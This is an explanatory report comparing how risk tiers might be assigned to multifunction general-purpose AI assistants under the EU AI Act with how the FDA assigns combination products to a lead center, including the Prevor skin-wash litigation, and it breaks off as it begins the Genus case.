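# Assigning risk tiers to general-purpose AI systems that perform many functions

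## Why is a system with many functions hard to place in one risk tier?

A general-purpose AI system is a product, such as a chatbot, that serves many purposes. One assistant can draft a letter, fix a computer program, explain a blood test and rank job applications. Governments and AI companies manage the dangers of such products partly through risk tiers, which are legal or internal categories that determine how strict the requirements for a system are. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, sets mandatory requirements for high-risk ones and leaves the rest largely unregulated (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, 2026).

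Risk tiers suit a product that does one thing, such as software that looks for tumors in scans. A regulator can ask how likely the software is to miss a tumor and how much harm a miss would do, which covers the two parts of risk under the Act, the probability of harm and its severity. For an assistant, the answers change with each function. The same product can write a clumsy birthday message, which would do little harm, and give a wrong answer about mixing two medicines, which could kill someone.

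Companies care which tier a system is given because higher tiers bring more obligations. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers who measure their own risks choose the method, or adjust the system's measurable features, to get it into a lower class. A system with many functions gives them more opportunity to do this because someone first has to decide which functions count.

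### Model, system, function, capability, purpose

People often use "model" and "system" interchangeably. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most blurred the boundary between the two. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that ties the pieces together. Under these definitions, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot and any database the chatbot searches for answers are part of the system. The European Commission similarly reasons that AI agents, which are AI products that carry out tasks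 with some independence, usually count as systems because they usually have an interface.

Sun and colleagues discuss two cases that show how a duty placed only on the model or only on the system built around it can miss problems in the other. In China, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added at the system level had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but these changed only the product, and the disputed data may already have affected the model.

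The AI Act defines general-purpose AI models and general-purpose AI systems separately. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. By contrast, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* describes a specialized model that might only spot faulty components on a production line. A general-purpose AI system runs on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. A product that only checks contracts is therefore not a general-purpose system, even if it is built on a very general model.

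A function is a kind of task that a system performs for its users, such as coding or answering health questions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and medical devices, defines the term for products that do several things. Its *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) describes a function as a distinct purpose of the product, which may be all or only part of its intended use. In an example from an FDA presentation, a product meant to analyze data has one function, while a product meant to store, transfer and analyze data has three.

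The number of functions a system has depends on how finely someone describes it. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, notes that people can specify what an artifact is for at different levels of detail, and that more detailed descriptions pick out narrower classes of things. "Answering health questions" could be counted as one function or forty. Nothing in the software determines which count is right, and one of the rules below is very sensitive to the count.

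A capability is something a model is able to do, whether or not any product offers it. The Act doesn't define the word in general, but it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, and it ties its category of systemic risk to them. A model might be very good at finding security holes in other people's software while the assistant built on it declines all such requests. The model then has a capability that isn't available as a function, at least until someone gets around the refusal or builds a different product on the same model.

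Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of that use. This text matters because, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on the domain where people apply it, not on how engineers built it. The concept comes from product safety law, and CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* points out that it fits poorly with products such as ChatGPT, which have no specific purpose. A manual can cover every sensible use of a kettle, but nobody can write one that does the same for a chatbot. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address this gap by presuming that a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider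 excludes high-risk uses across all the relevant documents. Ferrario wants providers to state purposes precisely enough for someone to test them, including the purposes of systems that generate content.

Suppose a recruiter pastes twenty résumés into an assistant and asks for the best five. The model's ability to compare résumés is a capability, and ranking them on request is a function. Whether hiring is an intended purpose depends on the provider's documents, which may well not offer the product for hiring even if thousands of recruiters use it that way. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. But a tier based on the provider's documents can still differ from one based on what users do.

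### Who leads, how strict, and which duties

People who argue about where a system belongs often treat three decisions as one: which regulator leads, how strict the tier is, and what the provider has to do.

Recent European law shows that who supervises an AI system is a separate question from which risk tier it belongs in. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI Office, a body within the Commission, gets sole authority over AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include law enforcement, border management, the administration of justice, some financial institutions and products that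 already have their own safety legislation. So an assistant's supervisor may change when a police force starts using it. The systems under the AI Office can also differ widely in risk, from a harmless writing aid to something that needs close control.

A tier also doesn't determine a provider's specific duties. Answering health questions and sorting job applications might both deserve the strictest tier, but they go wrong in different ways and need different tests. For health answers, a provider should test medical accuracy and check that the assistant sends emergencies to a doctor. For job applications, it should test whether equally qualified people get different rankings because of their sex or ethnic origin. The Act partly allows for this, as Gasiola and colleagues point out, because its requirements for high-risk systems also scale with each system's intended purpose and concrete risks.

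Choosing a system's regulator and setting its risk tier are separate decisions, so a legislator can use a different method for each. The legislator might choose the regulator based on the system's main function and set the tier based on its most dangerous one. Much of the disagreement over general-purpose systems is easier to follow once it is clear which decision each side is discussing.

### Three rules and an invented assistant

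To state the options exactly, we number a system's functions i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. t(i) is the tier function i would get if it stood alone, with higher numbers stricter. s(i) is its share of all use, so the shares add up to 100%. D(i) is the set of duties particular to function i, and D(0) is the common set the provider owes for the whole system, however people use it.

- **Riskiest-use rule.** The whole system takes the tier of its most dangerous function: T = max t(i).
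- **Dominant-function rule.** The whole system takes the tier of its main function: T = t(m), where m is the function with the largest s(i). A variant uses the main function to choose the regulator instead.
- **Layered duties.** The system gets no single T. The provider owes D(0) plus D(i) for each function i that applies.

The next example is an assistant with five functions. The assistant, its shares and its tiers are invented, and the tiers do not correspond to those of any actual law.

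| Function | Share of use s(i) | Tier alone t(i) | Riskiest-use rule | Dominant-function rule | Layered duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafting | 50% | 1 | 3 | 1 | D(0) + D(1) |
| 2. General questions | 30% | 1 | 3 | 1 | D(0) + D(2) |
| 3. Coding | 14% | 2 | 3 | 1 | D(0) + D(3) |
| 4. Health questions | 5% | 3 | 3 | 1 | D(0) + D(4) |
| 5. Sorting job applications | 1% | 3 | 3 | 1 | D(0) + D(5) |

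The riskiest-use rule places the assistant in tier 3 because it answers health questions and sorts job applications. These two functions make up only 6% of use, but the provider must also meet tier 3 duties for the other 94%, which would carry lighter duties on its own. The rule also weakens the incentive to limit risky functions. If the provider removes the sorting of job applications, the assistant stays in tier 3 because of the health questions, so the provider has to remove both functions to reach tier 2. A provider already in the top tier can also add another top-tier function without changing tier.

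The dominant-function rule puts the same assistant in tier 1, because half of its use is drafting. A fifth of its use (coding, health questions and job applications) then gets lighter duties than it would alone, and the 6% that would be in tier 3 is placed two tiers too low. Even a small share can be many requests. If the assistant handles ten million requests a day, 1% means 100,000 requests a day to sort job applications. Share of use is at best a rough guide to how often harm might occur, and it doesn't measure how bad the harm would be.

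The largest-function rule also depends on how finely someone divides the functions. If drafting is split into five kinds (letters, reports, speeches and so on) at 10% each, and general questions into three kinds at 10% each, coding becomes the largest function at 14%. The assistant then moves from tier 1 to tier 2, although no user has done anything differently. The same split does not change the tier under the riskiest-use rule, provided that each piece keeps the tier of the function it came from.

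Averaging the assistant's tiers, weighted by use, gives 1.26, which rounds to 1 and again obscures the dangerous 6%. Averaging is also questionable because tiers are ranks, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the AI Act as putting severity first when it classifies risks. Under that interpretation, an average dominated by harmless uses would be a poor fit.

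In principle, layering avoids both errors. Every request falls under D(0), which might include security and the reporting of serious incidents. Health questions add medical testing, job applications add checks for discrimination, and drafting may add nothing, in which case D(1) is empty. But someone must still decide whether a function applies because the provider advertises it, because many people use the system for it, or because the model is capable of it. Single requests can also be hard to classify. A manager who pastes in five résumés and asks for a polite rejection letter to the weakest candidate has asked for both sorting and drafting.

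### The comparison with combination products

Medical regulators have long faced a version of this problem. A combination product is a medical product made of two or more of a drug, a device and a biological product. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Combination Products* gives examples such as a stent that releases a drug, a prefilled syringe, and a first-aid kit that holds both bandages and antibiotic ointment. Drugs, devices and biologics each have their own rules and routes to market, so one product falls under several legal regimes and someone must decide which governs. The FDA gives the lead to one of its centers according to the product's primary mode of action, the one expected to contribute most to the intended therapeutic effect. This is close to a dominant-function rule, though the FDA uses it to choose a regulator. In a 2013 rule published in the Federal Register, the FDA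 stated that the constituent parts keep their regulatory status after a company combines them, and that the manufacturing requirements for each part continue to apply. The FDA has had an office devoted to these products since December 2002, long enough for the method's weaknesses to show. Foundation models are a harder case than a stent with two parts. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares them to a Swiss army knife with uses that nobody can list in advance.

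## How does the FDA decide who regulates a combination product?

The FDA first checks that the product is a combination product. It then works out what each part does and which part contributes most to the intended medical effect. If it can't tell which part that is, it uses two fallback tests. Finally, it assigns the lead to its center for drugs, for devices, or for biologics such as vaccines and blood products.

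### What counts as a combination product

The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Product Jurisdiction* (2021) covers four arrangements:

- One product that physically or chemically joins its parts, such as a stent with a drug coating.
- One package that holds separate products, such as a first-aid kit.
- A separately packaged product whose labeling ties it to one specific approved product. The intended effect must require both, and the approved product's own label would have to change, for instance to show a new dose.
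- A separately packaged experimental product whose labeling ties it to another specific experimental product, again where the intended effect requires both.

Many drugs and devices that people use together are not on this list. According to the FDA in the Federal Register (2005), it typically regulates an empty, general-purpose delivery device as a device, because it is neither packaged with nor labeled for a particular drug. An ordinary empty syringe is therefore a device, while a syringe that the manufacturer sells prefilled is a combination product. A tablet containing two drugs is also not a combination product, because both parts are drugs.

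### Section 503(g) and the 2005 rule

Section 503(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 1990, requires the FDA to assign each combination product to a center according to the product's primary mode of action. The agency issued procedures for this in 1991, but for more than a decade neither the statute nor the regulations defined "primary mode of action," even though companies had to identify their product's and recommend a center on that basis. The FDA acknowledged that the assignments could look unpredictable, because two slightly different products sometimes went to different centers.

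The definition appeared in August 2005, in the same Federal Register notice, and has two stages. A mode of action is how a product achieves its maker's intended therapeutic effect. "Therapeutic" is defined broadly to include diagnosing or preventing disease and affecting any structure or function of the body. One commenter worried that the word would lead to more products being assigned to the drug and biologics centers. The FDA replied that the broad meaning also covers what devices do.

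The FDA then assigns each constituent part one of three modes of action by elimination. A part has a biological mode of action if it acts by means of a vaccine, a blood component, a toxin or a similar substance. Otherwise, it has a device mode of action if it meets the legal definition of a device and does not achieve its main purposes through chemical action in the body or by being metabolized. A part that fits neither description has a drug mode of action if it meets the definition of a drug. The FDA chose this order because the statutory definitions overlap. Devices and many biologics also meet the broad definition of a drug, so without exclusive categories almost every part would have had a drug mode of action.

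The FDA identifies the primary mode of action, the one that contributes most, by considering the intended use of the whole product, the intended effect of each part, how long each part keeps contributing, and any data from the company or the scientific literature. The answer has to be reasonably certain, which the agency explains as meaning that knowledgeable experts would not doubt it given the evidence available at the time. This measure of dominance differs from the share of use in the invented assistant above. Even a part that works for only a few minutes could be primary if most of the benefit came from it.

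In 2016 Congress wrote a nearly identical definition into the statute and gave companies more ways to object. Section 503(g) (current text, govinfo) bars the FDA from concluding that a product's primary mode of action is that of a drug or biologic solely because the product has some chemical action in the body. A company that disagrees with a determination can demand a scientific rationale. It can also propose studies to show whether the chemical action matters, and it and the FDA then have up to 90 days to try to agree on a design. The original determination stands until the FDA has considered the results and issued a new one. Classification disputes have also reached the courts. FDA Law Blog's *The RFD Process* (2025) recounts that a district court twice vacated the agency's decision to regulate Prevor's skin wash as a drug.

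### Benefit first, risk last

The regulation that governs assignment, which eCFR's *Designated agency component* gives as it stood in June 2026, still has the order that the FDA adopted in 2005:

1. If one mode of action clearly contributes most to the intended effects, the center for that kind of product leads.
2. If nobody can tell with reasonable certainty, the lead goes to a center that already regulates combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness, taking the product as a whole.
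3. If no such products exist, the lead goes to the center with the most expertise in the most significant safety and effectiveness questions that the new product raises.

The procedure therefore starts from what the product is supposed to achieve. The FDA first considers safety at step 2, where it asks only whether a center has seen similar safety questions before. It does not consider which of the product's problems matter most until step 3.

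The FDA's explanation is partly that the statute requires assignment by primary mode of action, so the agency could not have put risk first. It needed the fallbacks for what it called a small subset of products. Some companies ask for an assignment so early in development that nobody yet knows which part will do more, and some products have two actions, neither of which serves the other. Precedent comes first among the fallbacks because several commenters had asked the FDA to consider how it had assigned similar products, and the agency agreed that both precedent and expertise were important.

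Many commenters also wanted the FDA to compare the risks of a product's parts. The agency called this an important consideration and included it in the last step. But when one commenter suggested that relative risk would decide most of these cases, the FDA disagreed, describing risk as "one factor that the agency may consider". In step 3, the FDA asks which component raises greater risks, whether the device has a novel design or could fail in clinically significant ways, whether the drug has a narrow therapeutic index (a small gap between a dose that works and one that harms), how fragile the biological molecule is, and whether the agency has already approved either part. It said it might give some factors more weight than others, depending on the product.

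Another exchange in the notice shows how little the hazards of a secondary part affect step 1. A commenter asked whether it would matter that the drug in a combination was an old generic, or that the company had changed its dose only slightly. Both facts bear on how much new risk the drug adds. The FDA answered that they would not affect the primary mode of action and that it would consider them, where appropriate, only at the last step.

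### A stent, and a harder case

A drug-eluting stent is a small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed artery open while its coating slowly releases a drug. The drug limits the growth of new tissue, which could otherwise block the artery again. The FDA concluded that the scaffold does the main job and that the drug has a secondary role in making the bare stent safer or more effective. According to FDA's *Jurisdictional Update*, which covers several requests about such stents, the device center therefore took the lead and consulted the drug center. The decision came at step 1, so the FDA did not need to ask whether the drug was the riskier part.

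An implant that releases a drug may be assigned to either the drug center or the device center. In one hypothetical case in the Federal Register notice, a surgeon implants a disc that slowly releases chemotherapy at the site of a tumor. The disc is there to deliver the drug, so the drug center leads. In another case, an implant blocks a tumor's blood supply and also releases a cancer drug. The FDA supposed that data showed the implant alone was much more effective than the drug alone, so it gave the lead to the device center. It added that the assignment could change if a company used the implant for another condition or with another drug. A product with two intended uses may go to two centers, one for each use, although the FDA said it would try to limit the disruption.

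The harder case is a contact lens that corrects vision and also releases a drug for the eye disease glaucoma. The lens does not need the drug to correct vision, and the patient could take the drug without the lens. Combining them mainly simplifies the patient's daily routine. Neither action is subordinate to the other, so step 1 does not determine which center regulates the lens. Step 2 concerns the product as a whole, so it is not enough that the device center has experience with corrective lenses and the drug center with glaucoma drugs. In this hypothetical, nobody has yet asked the FDA to review a product that does both.

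That leaves step 3. The FDA judged that the most significant questions concerned the drug's properties, manufacture and effectiveness in patients. The questions about the lens were more routine. The drug center also had experience with other drugs delivered through contact lenses, so the FDA gave it the lead.

The notice then describes a hypothetical second lens, identical in all material respects, whose maker asks for an assignment later. The FDA assigns it to the drug center at step 2, without weighing the safety questions again, because that center already regulates a similar combination product. Following precedent keeps assignments consistent, but it makes the first assignment of a new kind of product unusually important.

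The notice works through several more products:

| Hypothetical product | How the FDA reasons | Step that decides | Lead center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fusion cage coated with a protein that encourages bone growth | The cage stabilizes the spine and can succeed without bone growth inside it | 1 | Devices |
| Organ-shaped scaffold seeded with the patient's own cells | A working organ depends mainly on the cells | 1 | Biologics |
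| Tampon with genetically modified bacteria against infection | Two independent actions; the tampon is routine, while the bacteria raise questions about dose, purity and genetic changes | 3 | Biologics |
| Spinal implant that releases a painkiller | Two independent actions; the implant's strength and wear raise the most significant questions | 3 | Devices |

The spinal implant shows that the last step does not always favor the drug. The FDA accepted that a new way of delivering a painkiller raises important questions, but it considered a mechanical failure of the implant more significant. The device center would therefore lead and consult the drug center about the painkiller.

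### Asking for an assignment

A company can send its application to the center it thinks is right without asking the FDA first, and that center will redirect it if necessary. The three centers signed agreements in 1991 that assign broad categories of product to a center. For example, a device that comes filled with a drug and exists mainly to deliver it goes to the drug center. These agreements don't bind the agency, and they predate many kinds of product. When the right center is unclear or disputed, the company can make a formal or informal request to the Office of Combination Products.

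A formal request, called a Request for Designation, is limited to 15 pages, including attachments. The company describes the product, its composition, its manufacture and every known mode of action, and recommends a lead center. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the office checks within five working days whether the request is complete. Once it accepts the request, it has 60 days to issue a decision. If it misses that deadline, the company's recommendation becomes the assignment. The company has 15 days after a decision to ask for reconsideration, in at most five pages and without new information. The FDA can later change the assignment only if the company consents, or if the change is needed to protect public health or for other compelling reasons.

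The FDA's answer to an informal request, or Pre-Request for Designation, does not bind the agency. The request has no page limit, and the company can discuss the product with the agency during the review. Companies seem to prefer this route by a wide margin. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy the FDA hired to assess its procedures, studied 46 informal requests and only 3 formal ones whose reviews ended between September 2018 and January 2020. In its *Assessment of Combination Product Review Practices in PDUFA VI* (2020), companies said they preferred informal requests because they allowed more contact with the agency and had more flexible requirements.

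The FDA had to ask for more information before it could begin assessing 57% of the informal requests, and some took four rounds of clarification. Most often it wanted a better explanation of how the product worked or what was in it. Some information was missing because the product was at an early stage, and some because companies were reluctant to share information that might not support the center they wanted. The median time from receipt to response was 66 days, and the mean was 83. Times ranged from 1 day to 348, though two unusual cases account for most of the spread. The three formal requests took 64 or 65 days each.

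So the informal route was not noticeably faster for a typical product, and it could be far slower. But three formal requests are too few to support much of a comparison, and Eastern Research Group left out products led by the device center.

Newer figures suggest that incomplete requests remain the main obstacle. In fiscal year 2024, the office received 48 formal requests and found that 34 (71%) lacked the information it needed to accept them, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. It issued 11 formal decisions that year, all within the 60-day limit, with a median of 60 days. These times don't measure a company's total wait, because the clock starts only after the office accepts a request. The office also completed 39 informal assessments, with a median review time of 45 days. That median is not directly comparable with Eastern Research Group's 66 days, because the office's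 target runs from when it has enough information. James Bertram, who directs the office, later told a conference that a number of staff had left over the past year but many experienced people remained, according to RAPS's *OCP director office continues to operate normally*.

### What the assignment leaves in place

In 2005, commenters asked whether a product's primary mode of action would also determine which legal requirements apply. The FDA answered that it determines only which center the product is assigned to. So the agency picks the lead center by something like a dominant-function rule, but much of what the company must then do is closer to layered duties.

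The other centers stay involved through consultation. Under FDA's *Inter-Center Consult Request Process* (2018), the lead center identifies the expertise it lacks and sends specific questions to another center, which assigns a reviewer and answers them in writing. That reviewer joins the lead center's team but should stick to the questions. If the consulted center sees another problem, it has to raise it with the lead center, which decides whether to widen the request. The lead center may reject the advice, although it should discuss the disagreement before acting. The consulted center can take a serious dispute to more senior officials.

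The lead center rarely works alone. The FDA counted 1,162 consultations on combination products in fiscal 2024, including 704 requests from the drug center to the device center and 346 in the other direction. One product can generate several consultations, and replies often come late.

The type and number of marketing applications are harder to separate from the choice of lead center. In 2005 the FDA said it would decide case by case whether a product needed one application or several, and of what type. Section 503(g) now requires the agency to use a single application "whenever appropriate", though companies may still submit separate ones for the constituent parts unless the FDA decides that a single application is necessary. Brennan (2019), in *Combo Product Reviews*, reported draft FDA guidance under which the primary mode of action also determines the type of application. Under this guidance,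 a device-led product uses one of the device routes, a drug-led product one of the drug routes, and a biologic-led product a biologics license application. The choice of lead center therefore affects a company's path to market more than the FDA suggested in 2005, which may partly explain why some companies are selective about what they tell the office.

Manufacturing duties, by contrast, depend on the product's parts, whichever center leads. Under Part 4 of the FDA's regulations, set out in eCFR's *Regulation of Combination Products*, a product with a drug part comes under the drug manufacturing rules and a product with a device part comes under the device quality rules. The maker of a drug-eluting stent must meet both sets of rules. It can comply with each in full, or follow one and add listed requirements from the other. If it follows the device rules, it must add eight drug provisions,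 including expiration dates, stability testing, reserve samples and testing before release. If it follows the drug rules, it must add device requirements in six areas, including design, purchasing, complaint handling and servicing.

The shortcut has limits. If a company makes the drug part at a separate site, that site must meet the drug rules in full. A biological part must meet all the manufacturing requirements it would face alone. If two rules conflict, the one more specific to the part in question prevails.

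Part 4 refers to the rules for each kind of product, so it can accommodate changes in them. New device quality rules based on an international standard took effect on February 2, 2026, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). The agency had to edit Part 4 to match, but it said in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) that the edits did not affect the manufacturing requirements for combination products.

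Safety reporting after a product reaches the market combines the two approaches. The company follows the reporting rules for the type of application the FDA approved and adds the reports specific to each other part. For a stent approved through a device application, the company files the ordinary device reports plus two kinds of drug report: field alerts about quality problems in distributed drugs, and prompt reports of serious, unexpected side effects. The side-effect reports are usually due within 15 days, but the deadline is 30 days for a product approved as a device, according to the eCFR. For a prefilled syringe approved as a drug, the company follows the drug reporting rules and also reports device malfunctions. One report can satisfy both sets of rules if it meets the content, deadline and submission requirements of each. If different companies hold the approvals for the parts, each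 must tell the others about a death or serious injury within five calendar days.

### Lead centers and device classes

The FDA sets a device's risk tier separately from deciding who regulates it. The tier, called class I, II or III, depends on how much control the agency needs to be reasonably sure that the device is safe and effective. General controls are enough for class I. Class II devices also need special controls, such as following a dedicated guidance document. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. A new kind of device is automatically in class III unless the FDA either finds it substantially equivalent to an existing device that doesn't need premarket approval or moves it to a lower class.

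A device can therefore change class while its intended use stays the same. In February 2005 the FDA put a system for collecting blood and preserving its RNA into class III, because it was not equivalent to any earlier device. The manufacturer petitioned ten days later, and in April the FDA moved the system to class II with special controls, which seemed sufficient to manage the risks it had identified, such as inaccurate results and delayed diagnosis.

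The FDA also reviews some combination products led by the device center more strictly than others. Its classification database lists coronary drug-eluting stents in class III, and they require premarket approval. Other products go through the less demanding 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to FDA figures, the agency received 33 510(k) applications for devices combined with drugs in fiscal 2024, but only 6 applications for premarket approval.

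The lead center doesn't always match the kind of product. The 2005 notice includes a hepatitis C treatment that combines interferon, a biologic, with the drug ribavirin. Its primary mode of action is biological, but the drug center leads because the FDA moved the review of certain therapeutic biologics there in 2003.

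## Where has assignment by primary mode of action failed?

Most of the documented problems arise before or after the FDA compares a product's parts. Before the comparison, the agency has to decide whether each part is a drug or a device, and companies have challenged that decision in court. Afterwards, the lead center needs timely advice from the other centers and often doesn't get it.

### Prevor's skin wash

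Prevor, a French company, makes Diphoterine Skin Wash for workers splashed with acids and other corrosive chemicals. The liquid comes in a pressurized can and is about 96% water and 4% diphoterine, a compound that binds to and neutralizes acids and bases. According to *Prevor v. Food and Drug Administration* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2012), the company had sold it as a device outside the United States since 1996.

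In August 2009 Prevor asked the FDA to confirm that the wash was a device. The company estimated that about 90% of the wash's effect came from physically rinsing chemicals off the skin and about 10% from neutralizing them. Both sides agreed that the can was a device, so the dispute was about the liquid. If the liquid was also a device, the product would not be a combination product, and the device center would regulate it. If the liquid was a drug, the FDA would have to compare its action with that of the can, which does little more than deliver the liquid.

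By law, a product is not a device if it achieves its "primary intended purposes through chemical action" in or on the body. The FDA assigned the wash to the drug center three times, and each time it interpreted those words differently.

| FDA decision | What the liquid was for | How much chemical action made it a drug |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009, confirmed on review in April 2011 | Washing chemicals off the skin and neutralizing them | Any on which a primary purpose depended, "even in part" |
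| May 2013 | Preventing and minimizing chemical burns | Enough to "meaningfully contribute" to that purpose |
| January 2015 | Preventing and minimizing chemical burns | Enough to "achieve" that purpose |

Prevor sued in 2011, and Judge Rosemary Collyer set aside the FDA's first decision in September 2012. Nobody disputed that the liquid had some chemical effect, but under the words "even in part", a device could not have even a trivial chemical effect. The FDA also had not explained why neutralizing was a primary rather than a secondary purpose of the wash, and it had dismissed Prevor's studies as flawed without citing any of its own.

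Collyer also objected that the FDA regulated a similar product as a device. Reactive Skin Decontamination Lotion comes with a sponge, and it too removes or neutralizes chemicals on the skin. The FDA explained that the sponge scrubs chemicals off, whereas the can in Prevor's product just sprays the liquid that removes or neutralizes them. Collyer found this distinction very weak, because the force of the spray also helps to wash chemicals away. The FDA had even classified medical maggots, which clean wounds, as devices, reasoning that they work mainly by physical action and that their enzymes only help.

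In its second decision, the FDA said it had confused what the wash was for with how it worked. Washing and neutralizing were two ways to serve one purpose, preventing and minimizing burns. The agency also conceded that it might have misclassified the lotion, and said it might well send that product to the drug center too if it were deciding today. It called the maggot decision a one-off.

### "Achieves" and "meaningfully contributes"

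Prevor sued again in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014), Collyer accepted the single purpose, largely because Prevor had used almost the same words in its own request. She also accepted the FDA's reasons for treating the lotion differently. But she rejected "meaningfully contributes" as a reading of "achieves", reasoning from the dictionary that achieving something means accomplishing it, not just helping.

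Suppose a liquid would prevent 80 burns out of 100 by rinsing alone and 10 more by neutralizing the chemical. Neutralizing clearly makes a meaningful contribution, so the liquid is a drug under the FDA's 2013 test. But it is much harder to say that chemical action is what achieves the prevention of burns.

The FDA argued that the law was ambiguous because it set no minimum amount of chemical action. Collyer replied that Congress didn't need to give an amount for the law to be clear. She also noted that in the 1976 version, a product was not a device if it achieved "any of its principal intended purposes" through chemical action. In 1990 Congress changed the phrase to "its primary intended purposes", which she took as a sign that it wanted fewer products to count as drugs.

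Her ruling did not require the FDA to quantify the chemical contribution, but showing that the product would not work as claimed without that contribution was not enough. She left the agency to set the threshold between "necessary" and "solely responsible." She also refused to declare the wash a device, since that would have meant overruling the agency's scientific findings. Thomas and Walsh (2014), in *Court Vacates FDA's Classification Decision (Again)*, argued that the wash should have been classified as a device, but their law firm represented Prevor.

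### The third decision

FDA's third decision, *Diphoterine® Skin Wash, Request for Designation* (2015), came five years and five months after Prevor's request. The agency adopted Collyer's definition of "achieve" and again assigned the wash to the drug center.

This time the FDA set out its evidence at length. A portable emergency shower, which prevents burns by rinsing, should deliver at least 20 gallons of water a minute for 15 minutes. Prevor's cans held 100 milliliters, 200 milliliters or 5 liters. If so little liquid prevents burns, the FDA reasoned, rinsing is unlikely to be the reason. The agency also cited two very similar studies in which researchers put acid on the backs of 20 rats. They left five rats unrinsed and rinsed three groups of five with saline, calcium gluconate or diphoterine solution, all at the same rate. After a week, the diphoterine group had healed best. Since all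 three liquids would have rinsed the skin about equally well, the FDA attributed the difference to chemistry.

The FDA used Prevor's own tests as evidence against it. In one, the company added liquid to a small, full beaker of a strong base and let it overflow. Bringing the contents down to a harmless level took 68 milliliters of the wash or 149 of water. In the other test, the beaker was large enough that nothing spilled, and the same change took 2.25 liters of the wash. Prevor argued that because 33 times as much wash was needed without the overflow, physical displacement must account for most of the wash's effect. The FDA compared the wash with water instead. By Prevor's own calculation, the second test would have taken about 1,000 liters of water, over 400 times the amount of wash. The agency called the 90% estimate "wholly unsupported" and added that beaker tests provide little evidence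 about spraying skin.

The evidence that the liquid works chemically looks fairly strong, even though the rat studies were small and measured healing rather than prevention. People affiliated with Prevor wrote several of the papers the FDA relied on, and they had good reason to describe the product accurately to customers and no reason to help the drug center. So the FDA may have reached the right answer in 2009 but needed five years to find a lawful justification for it.

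Even a sound 90% estimate might not have given the device center the lead. Under its rules, the FDA compares constituent parts, each of which has only one mode of action. Once the agency classifies the liquid as a drug, everything the liquid does, including the rinsing, counts as a drug's contribution. Prevor had argued in its original request that the device center should have the lead even if the wash was a combination product, because its main effect was physical. The FDA answered that this was the wrong comparison. The animal studies suggested that the liquid could work without the can, so the liquid was primary.

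### A $2.34 million label

Whether a product was classified as a drug or a device had a large effect on cost. FierceMedicalDevices reported that the fee for a 510(k) application, the less demanding device route, was $5,018 in fiscal year 2015. The fee for a new drug application was $2.34 million, more than 460 times as much, and a drug maker usually also had to pay for more demanding studies.

That comparison sets an expensive drug route against the cheap 510(k) device route, although a class III device would normally need premarket approval, which costs more. It was still realistic for Prevor, which submitted a 510(k) application and withdrew it after the device center warned that the wash might be a drug-led combination product.

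Device makers suspected that the FDA preferred to regulate combination products as drugs, the stricter route. FierceMedicalDevices cited a law firm's count that the agency designated 16 of 23 such products as drugs in fiscal year 2012. The count doesn't establish a bias, because many combination products, such as prefilled syringes, exist mainly to deliver a drug. The right share might be 16 of 23 or even higher.

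### What Congress changed in section 3038

In December 2016, Congress responded to the complaints about chemical action with section 3038 of the 21st Century Cures Act, a broad law on medical innovation. The section is roughly 15 pages long, all on combination products (Shapiro and Karst, 2016). It contains the clause that stops the FDA from inferring a drug or biologic primary mode of action from chemical action alone. That clause is aimed at reasoning like the "even in part" test of 2009.

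The section also gave companies the right to a scientific rationale and the right to propose studies. It lets them meet with the agency to settle what they must show to get a product approved.

The device industry was soon unhappy with how the FDA applied the law. RAPS's *AdvaMed Raises Questions With FDA's Combo Product Proposed Rule* (2018) describes the objections of AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, to the agency's proposed update of its regulations. The proposal still defined primary mode of action by greatest contribution. AdvaMed thought it overlooked the new clause on chemical action and wanted the FDA to affirm that clause's principle in its rules. Another industry group, the Combination Products Coalition, asked for assurance that the agency would consider all the evidence and keep appeals available.

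The clause probably would not have helped Prevor. It limits how the FDA compares the parts of a combination product, but Prevor lost at an earlier stage, when the agency decided that the liquid was a drug. By 2015 the FDA was also relying on evidence that neutralization produced the liquid's effect, not just on the presence of a chemical reaction. The right to propose studies might have been more useful, because Prevor could have agreed with the FDA on a test that resembled spraying skin before paying for beaker experiments.

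### Genus and the limits of the FDA's discretion

*Genus v. FDA* concerned a single article rather than a combination product. Genus Medical Technologies makes Vanilla SilQ, a drink containing barium sulfate that patients take before an X-ray. The barium coats the gut and absorbs the rays, so the gut stands out in the image. Products that improve medical images this way are called contrast agents.

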